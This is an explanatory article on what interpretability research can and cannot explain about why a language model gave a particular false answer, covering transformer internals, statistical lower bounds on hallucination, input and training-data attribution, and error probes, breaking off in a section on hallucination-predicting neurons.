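# Why a language model gave a particular false answer: what interpretability can and cannot explain

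## What it takes to explain one false answer

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a model computes which words are likely to come next, and it can answer questions by repeating that step. Some of its answers are fluent but false, and researchers call these hallucinations. Many researchers measure how often hallucinations occur and try to reduce them. Explaining why a particular model gave a particular false answer to a question is a different task, and it belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text.

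In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They ran the test in May 2025 and told the model to reply with just a day and month "if you know". In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn.

"Why did it give that answer?" runs three questions together. One is why the model answered at all, when the prompt offered a way out. Part of the reason may lie in how developers test models. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random date has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on such a test it still beats silence. But that reasoning applies equally to 3 July and 15 June, so it leaves open why the model gave this falsehood and not the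 truth. And whatever the computation turns out to be, there remains the question of what in training made the model compute that way. (Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how often a trained model must err, which concerns error rates and not any one birthday.)

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of findings from the social sciences, reports that people ordinarily split questions this way. They explain why an event P happened rather than some other event Q, which the review calls the foil. If Elizabeth opened a door, we can ask why she didn't leave it closed or why she didn't open the window instead, and a good answer to one question can be useless for the other. For the birthday, the foils are "I don't know", the autumn date, and whatever a differently trained model would have produced.

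### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

Nearly all current chatbots run on a type of neural network called a transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ does this in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

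h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here h is the residual stream, Attn is the attention module, and MLP is the feed-forward network (multi-layer perceptron). Because each step only adds to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier modules. Researchers can therefore ask how much a given module contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can attend to, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. Through attention, the last position of the birthday prompt can hold information about "Kalai", "birthday" and the requested format. The MLP works on each position separately.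 It maps the vector into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back. Barez and colleagues say that MLPs often retrieve facts, so if DeepSeek-V3 had stored Kalai's birthday, its MLP layers would be a natural place to look.

After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure uses these to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often less probable tokens are drawn. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

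If a chat app samples, the same prompt can yield 3 July on one attempt and 15 June on the next, although the model computed the same initial probabilities both times. The difference comes from the random draw, not from anything in the model's layers. The layers can account for why so much probability went to wrong dates and so little to an abstention.

The random draw of a token also matters more at some points in an answer than at others. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of a Llama model's token probabilities (how spread out they are) as it answered trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the first answer token and fell sharply afterwards, because the start of an answer constrains the rest.

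### Features

A model's activations, also called its hidden state, are the numbers it computes at a given layer and token. Individual activations are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are usually directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and also influences what the model does with that concept. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that neurons respond to unrelated concepts because a model represents many more features than its activation space has dimensions, so the directions overlap.

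A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature direction, and each α is its strength on this input. Nearly all the α's are zero. A person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "dates" or "unfamiliar name". Both the decomposition and the labelling can go wrong. The sum only approximates the original vector, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the extracted features may play no causal role. Even when a direction does steer behaviour, the model may also represent the concept in other ways.

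### Correlates, general causes and the cause of this error

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's hidden state at the end of a question whether the answer will be wrong. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information that correlates with error, but the model might not use that information when it answers. For example, the probe might have picked up only that the question names an obscure person.

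To find a cause, the researcher has to intervene. In activation patching, the researcher replaces some activations with those from another run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures the change in output. Studies commonly repeat this over many prompts and average the results. For a connection e inside the model, a dataset D of prompts q and a performance score L, the average effect is

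aₑ = (1/|D|) × Σ [L(q with e replaced) − L(q)].

A large average effect shows that the connection matters for this type of task, but the effect on any one prompt could still be zero or in the opposite direction.

Philosophers call this the difference between type and token causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates it with "Drowsy driving causes crashes" and "The drought caused the famine." The first is true in general, but a particular drowsy driver may have crashed because the brakes failed. Similarly, a mechanism that produces many false birthdays need not have produced this one.

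Interpretability research has mostly studied types of behavior, not single answers. Wu and Barez (2025) point out in *Query Circuits* that the usual circuits, meaning subsets of a model's connections that carry out some task, describe a capability across a dataset and do not explain why the model answered one query as it did. Single answers are also harder to explain accurately. Wu and Barez tested GPT-2 Small, an old model with 32,491 connections under their scheme, on sentences that it had to complete with the correct person's name. Limited to 1,000 connections, a circuit found by averaging over the dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the task. Circuits found by the same method for individual sentences recovered less than half on average, because they contained noise that averaging over the dataset had removed.

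### A standard for explaining one error

James Woodward's influential account of causal explanation provides a test for explanations of a false answer. In this account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about how the outcome would have changed if someone had changed the factors it cites. The entry repeats a well-known example of a bad explanation, that a man failed to become pregnant because he took birth control pills. The explanation fails because he would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Explaining a model's false answer about a birthday by citing an active "dates" feature is open to the same objection until somebody turns the feature off to see whether the answer changes.

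An explanation of a single false answer should identify a change that would have made the model answer correctly or abstain, and predict the effect of that change before it is tested. The change could be to an activation, a feature, the wording of the prompt or the training data, depending on which of the three questions is being asked. If the model samples its answers, the explanation should predict a change in probabilities, for example that suppressing a feature will raise the chance of "I don't know" from 5% to 80%. The ideal test of a change to the training data is to retrain the model on the altered data, but this is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers mostly estimate the result.

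Some changes pass this test but explain little. If a researcher types the correct date into the prompt, the model will probably repeat it, which shows only that models can copy. The first-token experiment of Sok and colleagues is an intermediate case. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let the models finish. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and in checks on Llama-3.1 a plausible but wrong one did too, so the effect depends on the right token. It also depends on how highly the model already ranked that token. The cue corrected about two in three errors when the right token ranked second to fifth, but fewer than one in three when it ranked below thousandth. Still, the token itself carries information about the answer,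 so Sok and colleagues call these errors "cue-recoverable" and test separately whether the model had stored the fact. The experiment shows that many answers go wrong at the first token, but not why the model ranked the wrong token highest.

The test can also miss a real cause. In the encyclopedia's example of preemption, a terminally ill patient dies of a morphine overdose. The morphine caused her death, even though the disease would have killed her without it. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours of neural networks similarly depend on redundant pathways, so a researcher may remove the component that produced an error and see another component produce the same error. It helps to also test the reverse, by keeping a circuit and replacing everything outside it with activations from a different run. Researchers call the circuit sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour, and necessary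 if removing it degrades the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits that are small, necessary and sufficient are rare, and a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so explanations usually meet this standard only in part.

### Missing knowledge, failed recall and learned falsehoods

The change that would have corrected a false answer depends on whether the model already had the right one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate errors in which the model lacks the right answer in its parameters from errors in which it has that answer and still gets the question wrong. The two kinds of error can look identical in the model's output.

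In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether a model has failed to store a fact or has stored it but cannot recall it. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they show the model the original passage up to the missing name and have it complete the sentence or answer a question there. To test recall, they ask four questions without the passage, two about where Oasis first played and two about who first played at the Boardwalk. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could write out their reasoning first.

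The definitions widen that gap somewhat, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. Wikipedia facts are also a favourable sample, and a computer scientist's birthday may well not be among them. But an independent pattern supports the distinction between storage and recall. In models built for reasoning, the extra reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall, and only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored.

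Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rephrasing instead. They take a question that a model got wrong and vary its wording, the instructions and the decoding settings without adding hints. If any variant yields the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, it is a confabulation. Questions that never yield the right answer but do yield an "I don't know" somewhere count as expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not regard as hallucination at all. They ran the procedure on two smallish models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B:

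| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With an added invitation to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The invitation had little effect on the illusions but turned most confabulations into expressed uncertainty. For many errors, then, a simple change produces an abstention, but no known rewording produces the truth. This is good evidence that why the model answered and why it did not give the truth have separate explanations. However, a single "I don't know" among all the variants is enough to move a question out of the confabulation category, and a single correct answer is enough to make it an illusion. Calderon and colleagues found no systematic effect of phrasing on recall. The two findings are compatible if rewording often acts like drawing another random sample, which occasionally produces an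 answer that already had modest probability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that a correct answer can have such low probability that greedy decoding never produces it, and that further training on the model's own rare successes can make it more likely.

A model can also learn a falsehood, such as a popular misconception repeated in its training text. It may then give the same wrong answer with high confidence however the question is phrased. The error would count as missing knowledge under the rephrasing test, but the consistency of the wrong answer distinguishes it. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates look more like missing or very weak knowledge than a false birthday learned from a web page, though three attempts are limited evidence.

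These kinds of error call for different explanations because different changes would correct them. If the model never learned the fact, searching inside it for the truth will find nothing, and only new information could have supplied it. The explanation should cover why the model did not abstain and what made one guess likelier than another. If the model learned the fact but failed to recall it, the explanation has to identify what kept the fact from the output, and intervening on the model's activations might restore it without outside information. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) adds an intermediate case, in which the model has no clear preference among several candidates that include the right answer, and suggests abstention as the remedy. If the model learned a falsehood, it may have retrieved it exactly as it retrieves true facts,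 so the explanation lies mostly in the training text. Teaching the model to abstain when unsure would not help much because, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) puts it, better calibration does not repair an incorrect internal picture of the world.

Confidence alone does not show whether a model gave a false answer because it lacked the correct one or despite being able to produce it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) identifies cases in which a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty under a particular prompt.

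### Calibration and telling right from wrong

Scoring answers only as right or wrong also hides the difference between a confident error and a suitably hedged one, which matters to users. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) criticises the usual evaluations for ignoring this difference. To capture it, researchers attach a confidence to each answer, either a stated confidence, which the model writes out when asked, or a number computed from its token probabilities. They then check that confidence in two different ways.

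Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 70%, about 70% should be right. The common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group b, and weight it by the group's size n:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

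Imagine three models that give the same ten answers, seven of them right, and differ only in confidence.

| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
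| 8 | right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 70% and is right 70% of the time, but its scores are useless for finding the errors because they are all the same. All 21 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is also perfectly calibrated, since four of its five answers at 80% are right and three of its five at 60%. The right answer scores higher in 8 of the 21 pairings, the scores tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 3. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. Model C is badly overconfident about its errors, with an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29, but it scores every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.

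Suppose a developer wants the model to abstain whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off. With Model A, any cut-off either keeps all ten answers or removes all ten. With Model B, a cut-off of 0.7 removes two errors and three right answers, but keeps answer 5, which has 80% confidence. With Model C, the worst calibrated of the three, a cut-off of 0.9 removes every error and no right answers. Real scores tend to fall between these cases. When Sok and colleagues used the entropy at the first answer token to predict errors on English questions, AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85 across 16 models.

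## What training statistics and training text can explain

A model's behaviour comes from its training, so researchers often look for the cause of a false answer in the training text. Some prove a minimum error rate for a model based on how facts are distributed in the text. Others start from a single false output and search for the words and documents that contributed to it.

### From judging answers to generating them

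A base model has learned to imitate a large body of text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model will usually produce errors even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof compares generating answers with the easier task of judging whether a proposed answer is valid.

Take questions about birthdays, with a fixed format for the date. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know". Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers from the training distribution and half are random wrong dates. Any language model can sit this test: a researcher counts an answer as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and as rejected otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

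err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, and err_IIV is its error rate on the "Is It Valid" (IIV) test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question, so the middle term is 2/364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much of the model's output lies above the 1/364 cut-off with how much of the training distribution does.

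A model can fail the test by accepting a wrong date, which requires giving that date a probability above 1/364. The date's weight in the test is only half of 1/364, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_IIV. The model can also fail by rejecting a true date. If δ is small, the model gives the answers below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid answers among them can have a combined probability of at most 2/364, so the rest goes to wrong dates.

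Without δ the bound would be false, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs. But such a model fits the training text badly and has a large δ. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its fit, so a well-trained model should have little to gain from rescaling. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

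### Facts that appear only once

For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that depends on the training text. They assume that the facts are arbitrary: each true date is random, and no date helps to predict another. They then count singletons, questions that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

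err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a training text consists of 1,000 birthday statements about invented people. It mentions 200 people once each and another 160 people five times each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. (It counts statements. As a share of people, the singletons would be 200 out of 360, or 56%.)

The singletons matter because their share of a sample can be used to estimate how often new people will appear, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements in a sample are about people it mentions only once, then about a fifth of further statements from the same source will be about people it doesn't mention at all. About 20% of questions from this source will therefore be about people unfamiliar to the model, whose birthdays it cannot work out. If it names a date whenever the source would, it will be wrong about them 364 times in 365,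 which gives an overall error rate of about 19.9%.

That is the intuition, but the formal bound is useless for so small a text. With N = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, and the bound falls far below zero. With 100 million statements in the same proportions, the third term shrinks to about 0.015:

err ≥ 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

So a well-calibrated base model must get at least 18% of such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% here, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

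The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to produce more errors, so these simplifications are reasonable for a lower bound. The proof also assumes that facts are arbitrary, which is more restrictive. This is true of birthdays, but many facts follow partly from others, so a model can sometimes infer a fact it has never read.

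Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That left open whether a model could stop hallucinating by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration would not be enough by itself. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, all training statements are true, so a model can hallucinate only if it innovates. Das and Srivastava prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, even if it is uncalibrated, because true statements are rare among all possible ones.

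Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a hallucination rate below the singleton share does not contradict the bound. They then fine-tuned small transformers on synthetic biographies. In T5-Small, repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The frequency of facts in training therefore affects how often a model hallucinates, but the size of the effect depends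 on the model, as does whether late repetition reduces or increases hallucination.

### Why the bound does not explain 3 July

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorises every date in its training text, including all the singletons, and makes errors only about people who never appear there. The proof uses the number of singletons to estimate how many people are missing from the text, so the bound does not predict that a model will be wrong about the 200 people who appear only once.

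For an unfamiliar person, that model abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date uniformly at random. If it answered "3 July", there would be nothing more to learn about why it chose July. Das and Srivastava state the underlying assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In this framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training data could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. These assumptions help prove a minimum error rate, but they leave no difference between 3 July and 15 June.

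The bound also applies only loosely to DeepSeek-V3's answers, because the model in the chat app had gone through later training and may no longer be calibrated in the way the proof requires. Kalai and colleagues say such guesses persist mainly because of how developers grade models. At most, the argument explains why a base model would produce some false birthdays, and it does not identify a change that would have corrected this one.

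Not all errors come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and counts correctly, so they regard V3 as a poor model for this task. One likely obstacle is that the model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" rather than as separate letters.

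### Finding the words that trigger a false answer

Real models favour some false answers over others, and certain words in the input can make a particular one more likely. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) try to find such words in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*. In one example, they gave Olmo-7B, a model with public training data, a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The model named singers born elsewhere, although Elvis Crespo would have fitted the description. When the text added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, the model became more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film.

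On this account, a model hallucinates when "more frequent but non-factual associations outweigh faithful ones". The associations run from subsequences of the prompt, which are tokens in their original order, possibly with gaps between them. The strength of an association is

Ψ = log [P(false output | subsequence in prompt) / P(false output)]

A value of zero means that the subsequence makes no difference. The tracing method looks for the subsequence with the highest value:

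1. Mark the false words in the model's output.
2. Create 512 variants of the prompt by masking random tokens and replacing each with a token that the model represents similarly. For example, "born" might become "died" or "founded".
3. Run the model on the variants and record which outputs contain the false words.
4. Compute Ψ for each token of the prompt, keep the 20 best, extend each by one more token, and repeat.
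5. Place the winning subsequence in new contexts and count how often the false words return.

For the last step, Sun and colleagues filled in the surrounding text with either random tokens, words from the language model BERT, words from GPT-4o-mini, or whole sentences that ChatGPT wrote around the subsequence. They took their prompts from the parts of HALoGEN, a benchmark of 10,923 prompts, where a program can check the answers. They compared their method with attention weights, LIME, gradient SHAP and ReAgent, which score how much each input token contributes to the output. The table gives the percentage of new contexts in which the false words reappeared, for subsequences half as long as the prompt.

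| Prompts | Olmo-7B, Sun and colleagues | Olmo-7B, best alternative | Llama-70B, Sun and colleagues | Llama-70B, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.3 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 4.9 |
| Scientific references | 48.4 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 14.7 |
| Code imports | 39.7 | 33.5 | 47.5 | 34.0 |
| Average of all seven sets | 42.5 | 27.5 | 46.5 | 19.8 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method. For a fixed false output, the subsequence with the highest Ψ is also the one after which that output is most probable, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The alternatives are designed to explain the output in its original context. The absolute numbers are still informative, because a falsehood that returns in over 40% of unrelated contexts can hardly be a product of the random draw of tokens.

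When GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from a link, it instead described a much more famous paper, on the optimisation method Adam. The tracing method picked out pieces of the link, including the first digits of the linked paper's number. With those pieces in place and random tokens around them, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper. The Adam paper's number starts with the same three digits, which may explain the association.

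Sun and colleagues could check such a guess for Olmo because its training corpus, Dolma, is public. For each subsequence, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contain the false words. This share correlated with how often the false words returned in the experiment (r = 0.72), which leaves about half the variation unexplained. Two unrelated phrases can also appear in the same long document, and nobody retrained Olmo without the documents that contain both to see whether the errors disappeared.

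The method comes closer to explaining one error than the statistical bound does, because it starts from a particular output and changes the input. But its main test shows only that a subsequence can produce the falsehood in other prompts, not that it was necessary in the original one. The method also probably works best when one false association is strong. Sun and colleagues put rare facts in a different category, where neither the true nor the false answer is strongly associated with the prompt. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave seem to belong in that category, and the low scores for biographies suggest that they would be hard to trace.

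### Finding the training documents behind an answer

Influence functions address the training text directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if developers had removed one training example and retrained the model. The formula, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it, is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training text and z′ is the answer under study. L is the loss, which falls as the model gives a text more probability. The gradient ∇L describes how small changes to the parameters would affect the loss, and the Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. The score is positive if learning z moves the parameters in a direction that also makes z′ more probable, in which case removing z should make z′ less probable. To investigate a false birthday, a researcher would use the false answer as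 z′ and rank the training texts by score.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is also impossible at their scale, so researchers approximate it. Even retraining the model without a given document would not always show whether that document caused the false answer, because the result depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training data. Removing one document at a time can also miss the combined effect of several documents. If fifty websites repeat a false birthday, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, even though together they caused the error.

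Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence-function approximations against actual retraining. They took a true fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and separated the training sentences that express it from the rest. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without such sentences, to confirm that the model had learned the fact from them. Then they checked whether the approximations ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked texts were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact, and the results varied with the method, the model's size and the kind of knowledge. The researchers also ranked texts by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one. This ranking could be reversed for a false answer, to look for texts that favoured "3 July" over the true date.

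Earlier results, reviewed by Sindlinger and colleagues, are less encouraging. Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, retrieved text that states a fact better than TrackStar, an influence method. However, such text is not always what produced the answer. Christoph and colleagues (2025) observed models recalling facts whose two entities never appeared together in the matched training text. They attribute this to related facts and to a general tendency to give certain answers. False answers could easily arise in the same way, without any document containing the falsehood.

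The choice of attribution method can greatly change which training documents appear responsible for an error. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, as influence functions do, while others used the model's hidden states, a separate model's text embeddings, or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately in how they ranked training documents, but agreement between types was low and depended on the task. Gradient methods are designed to estimate a document's effect on the model, whereas the others rank documents by similarity, on the assumption that similar text is influential. Because gradient and similarity methods often rank different documents highly, a document's close resemblance to an error is weak evidence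 that it caused the error.

Searching the training text for the false statement takes less work, and it is most useful when the model learned the falsehood from that text. The search may then find, for example, the pages that gave a wrong birthday. An empty result is harder to interpret. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes evidence that models piece memories together from passages that only partly overlap, and a search for exact wording would miss those passages.

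Outside researchers cannot run these searches for most widely used models. DeepSeek released the parameters of V3 but not its training text, so nobody outside the company can check whether any page in it gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July.

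## Reading errors from a model's hidden states

An error probe uses a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is false. Anyone with enough hardware can run DeepSeek-V3 and record these states as it answers. Some researchers take the success of error probes as a sign that hidden states encode whether an answer is false, while others argue that the probes mostly detect unfamiliar topics.

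### How to build an error probe

1. Ask the model thousands of questions with known answers. Sampling several answers per question often produces both right and wrong answers to the same question.
2. Label each answer right or wrong, usually by comparing its text with a reference answer. This is fast but imperfect. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, checked forty answers that they had labelled wrong and found one that was essentially right.
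3. Choose a layer and a token, and record the activations there for every answer.
4. Fit a classifier. The simplest is logistic regression, P(wrong) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the activation vector and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Some researchers use a small neural network instead.
5. Test the probe on questions that it was not trained on, and then on a different dataset.

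What a probe can reveal about causes depends on which token's activations it reads. The model has not yet written anything at the last token of the question, so activations there could influence the answer. Activations at the end of the answer come too late to have caused it, even if they predict very well that it is wrong.

### Shortcuts and transfer to new questions

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the hidden states that models computed while processing them. Because the researchers supplied the statements, the probes detected false text rather than a model's own mistakes. Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes on models' own answers, but found that a probe trained on one dataset worked poorly on others.

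One likely reason is that probes learn shortcuts. If short answers are more often right in the training data, a probe can score well by measuring length, and it will fail on a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to block such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word correctly describes the answer. The four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False" appear equally often, so neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

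They trained both kinds of probe only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on two other datasets as well. One of these, PopQA, contains questions about obscure people and things. The table gives the AUROC of neural-network probes.

| Model | Test questions | Standard probe | Probe with added word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| | HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
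| | PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| | HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| | PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| | HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| | PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The added word improved transfer in five of the six cases, but it does not block every shortcut. Suppose that 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long answers are wrong. A probe could predict that the word fits whenever "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one, and it would be correct 70% of the time using only the word and the answer's length. A linear probe can't combine these two clues unless the model has already combined them, but a neural network can. The linear method that did best on TriviaQA scored lower, at 0.63–0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56–0.66 on PopQA, but its scores are harder to explain by shortcuts.

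The two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens, so the labelling may not explain all of the improvement. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the new probes at the end of the answer, without an added word, the probes still worked in Gemma but were near chance in Llama and no better than chance in Qwen. Llama and Qwen may represent correctness differently at that point, or they may compute it only when they process the added word.

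Other results conflict on whether detectors work on new kinds of data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that all the detectors it analysed performed close to random on such data. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with linear probes that used only activations from the end of the question. Probes trained on trivia predicted the models' success on a range of other knowledge datasets, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These predictions were better than the confidence the models stated in advance.

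### H-Neurons

Most probes use a whole activation vector, so even a successful one doesn't show which parts of the model matter. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts false answers. A neuron here is one unit in the larger space that each MLP maps its input into. Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models they studied, has 348,160 neurons.

They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept only questions where the model was right all ten times or wrong all ten times, with no refusals. This left 1,000 questions of each kind. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer, so that they could treat filler such as "The answer is" separately.

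For each neuron j and token t, they computed how large the neuron's own output was compared with the output of its whole MLP module:

CETTⱼ,ₜ = ‖output of neuron j at t‖ / ‖output of the module at t‖

They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. Then they trained a logistic regression to pick out answer tokens from false answers, with everything else as the contrast. The regression minimised

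prediction loss + λ × Σⱼ |θⱼ|

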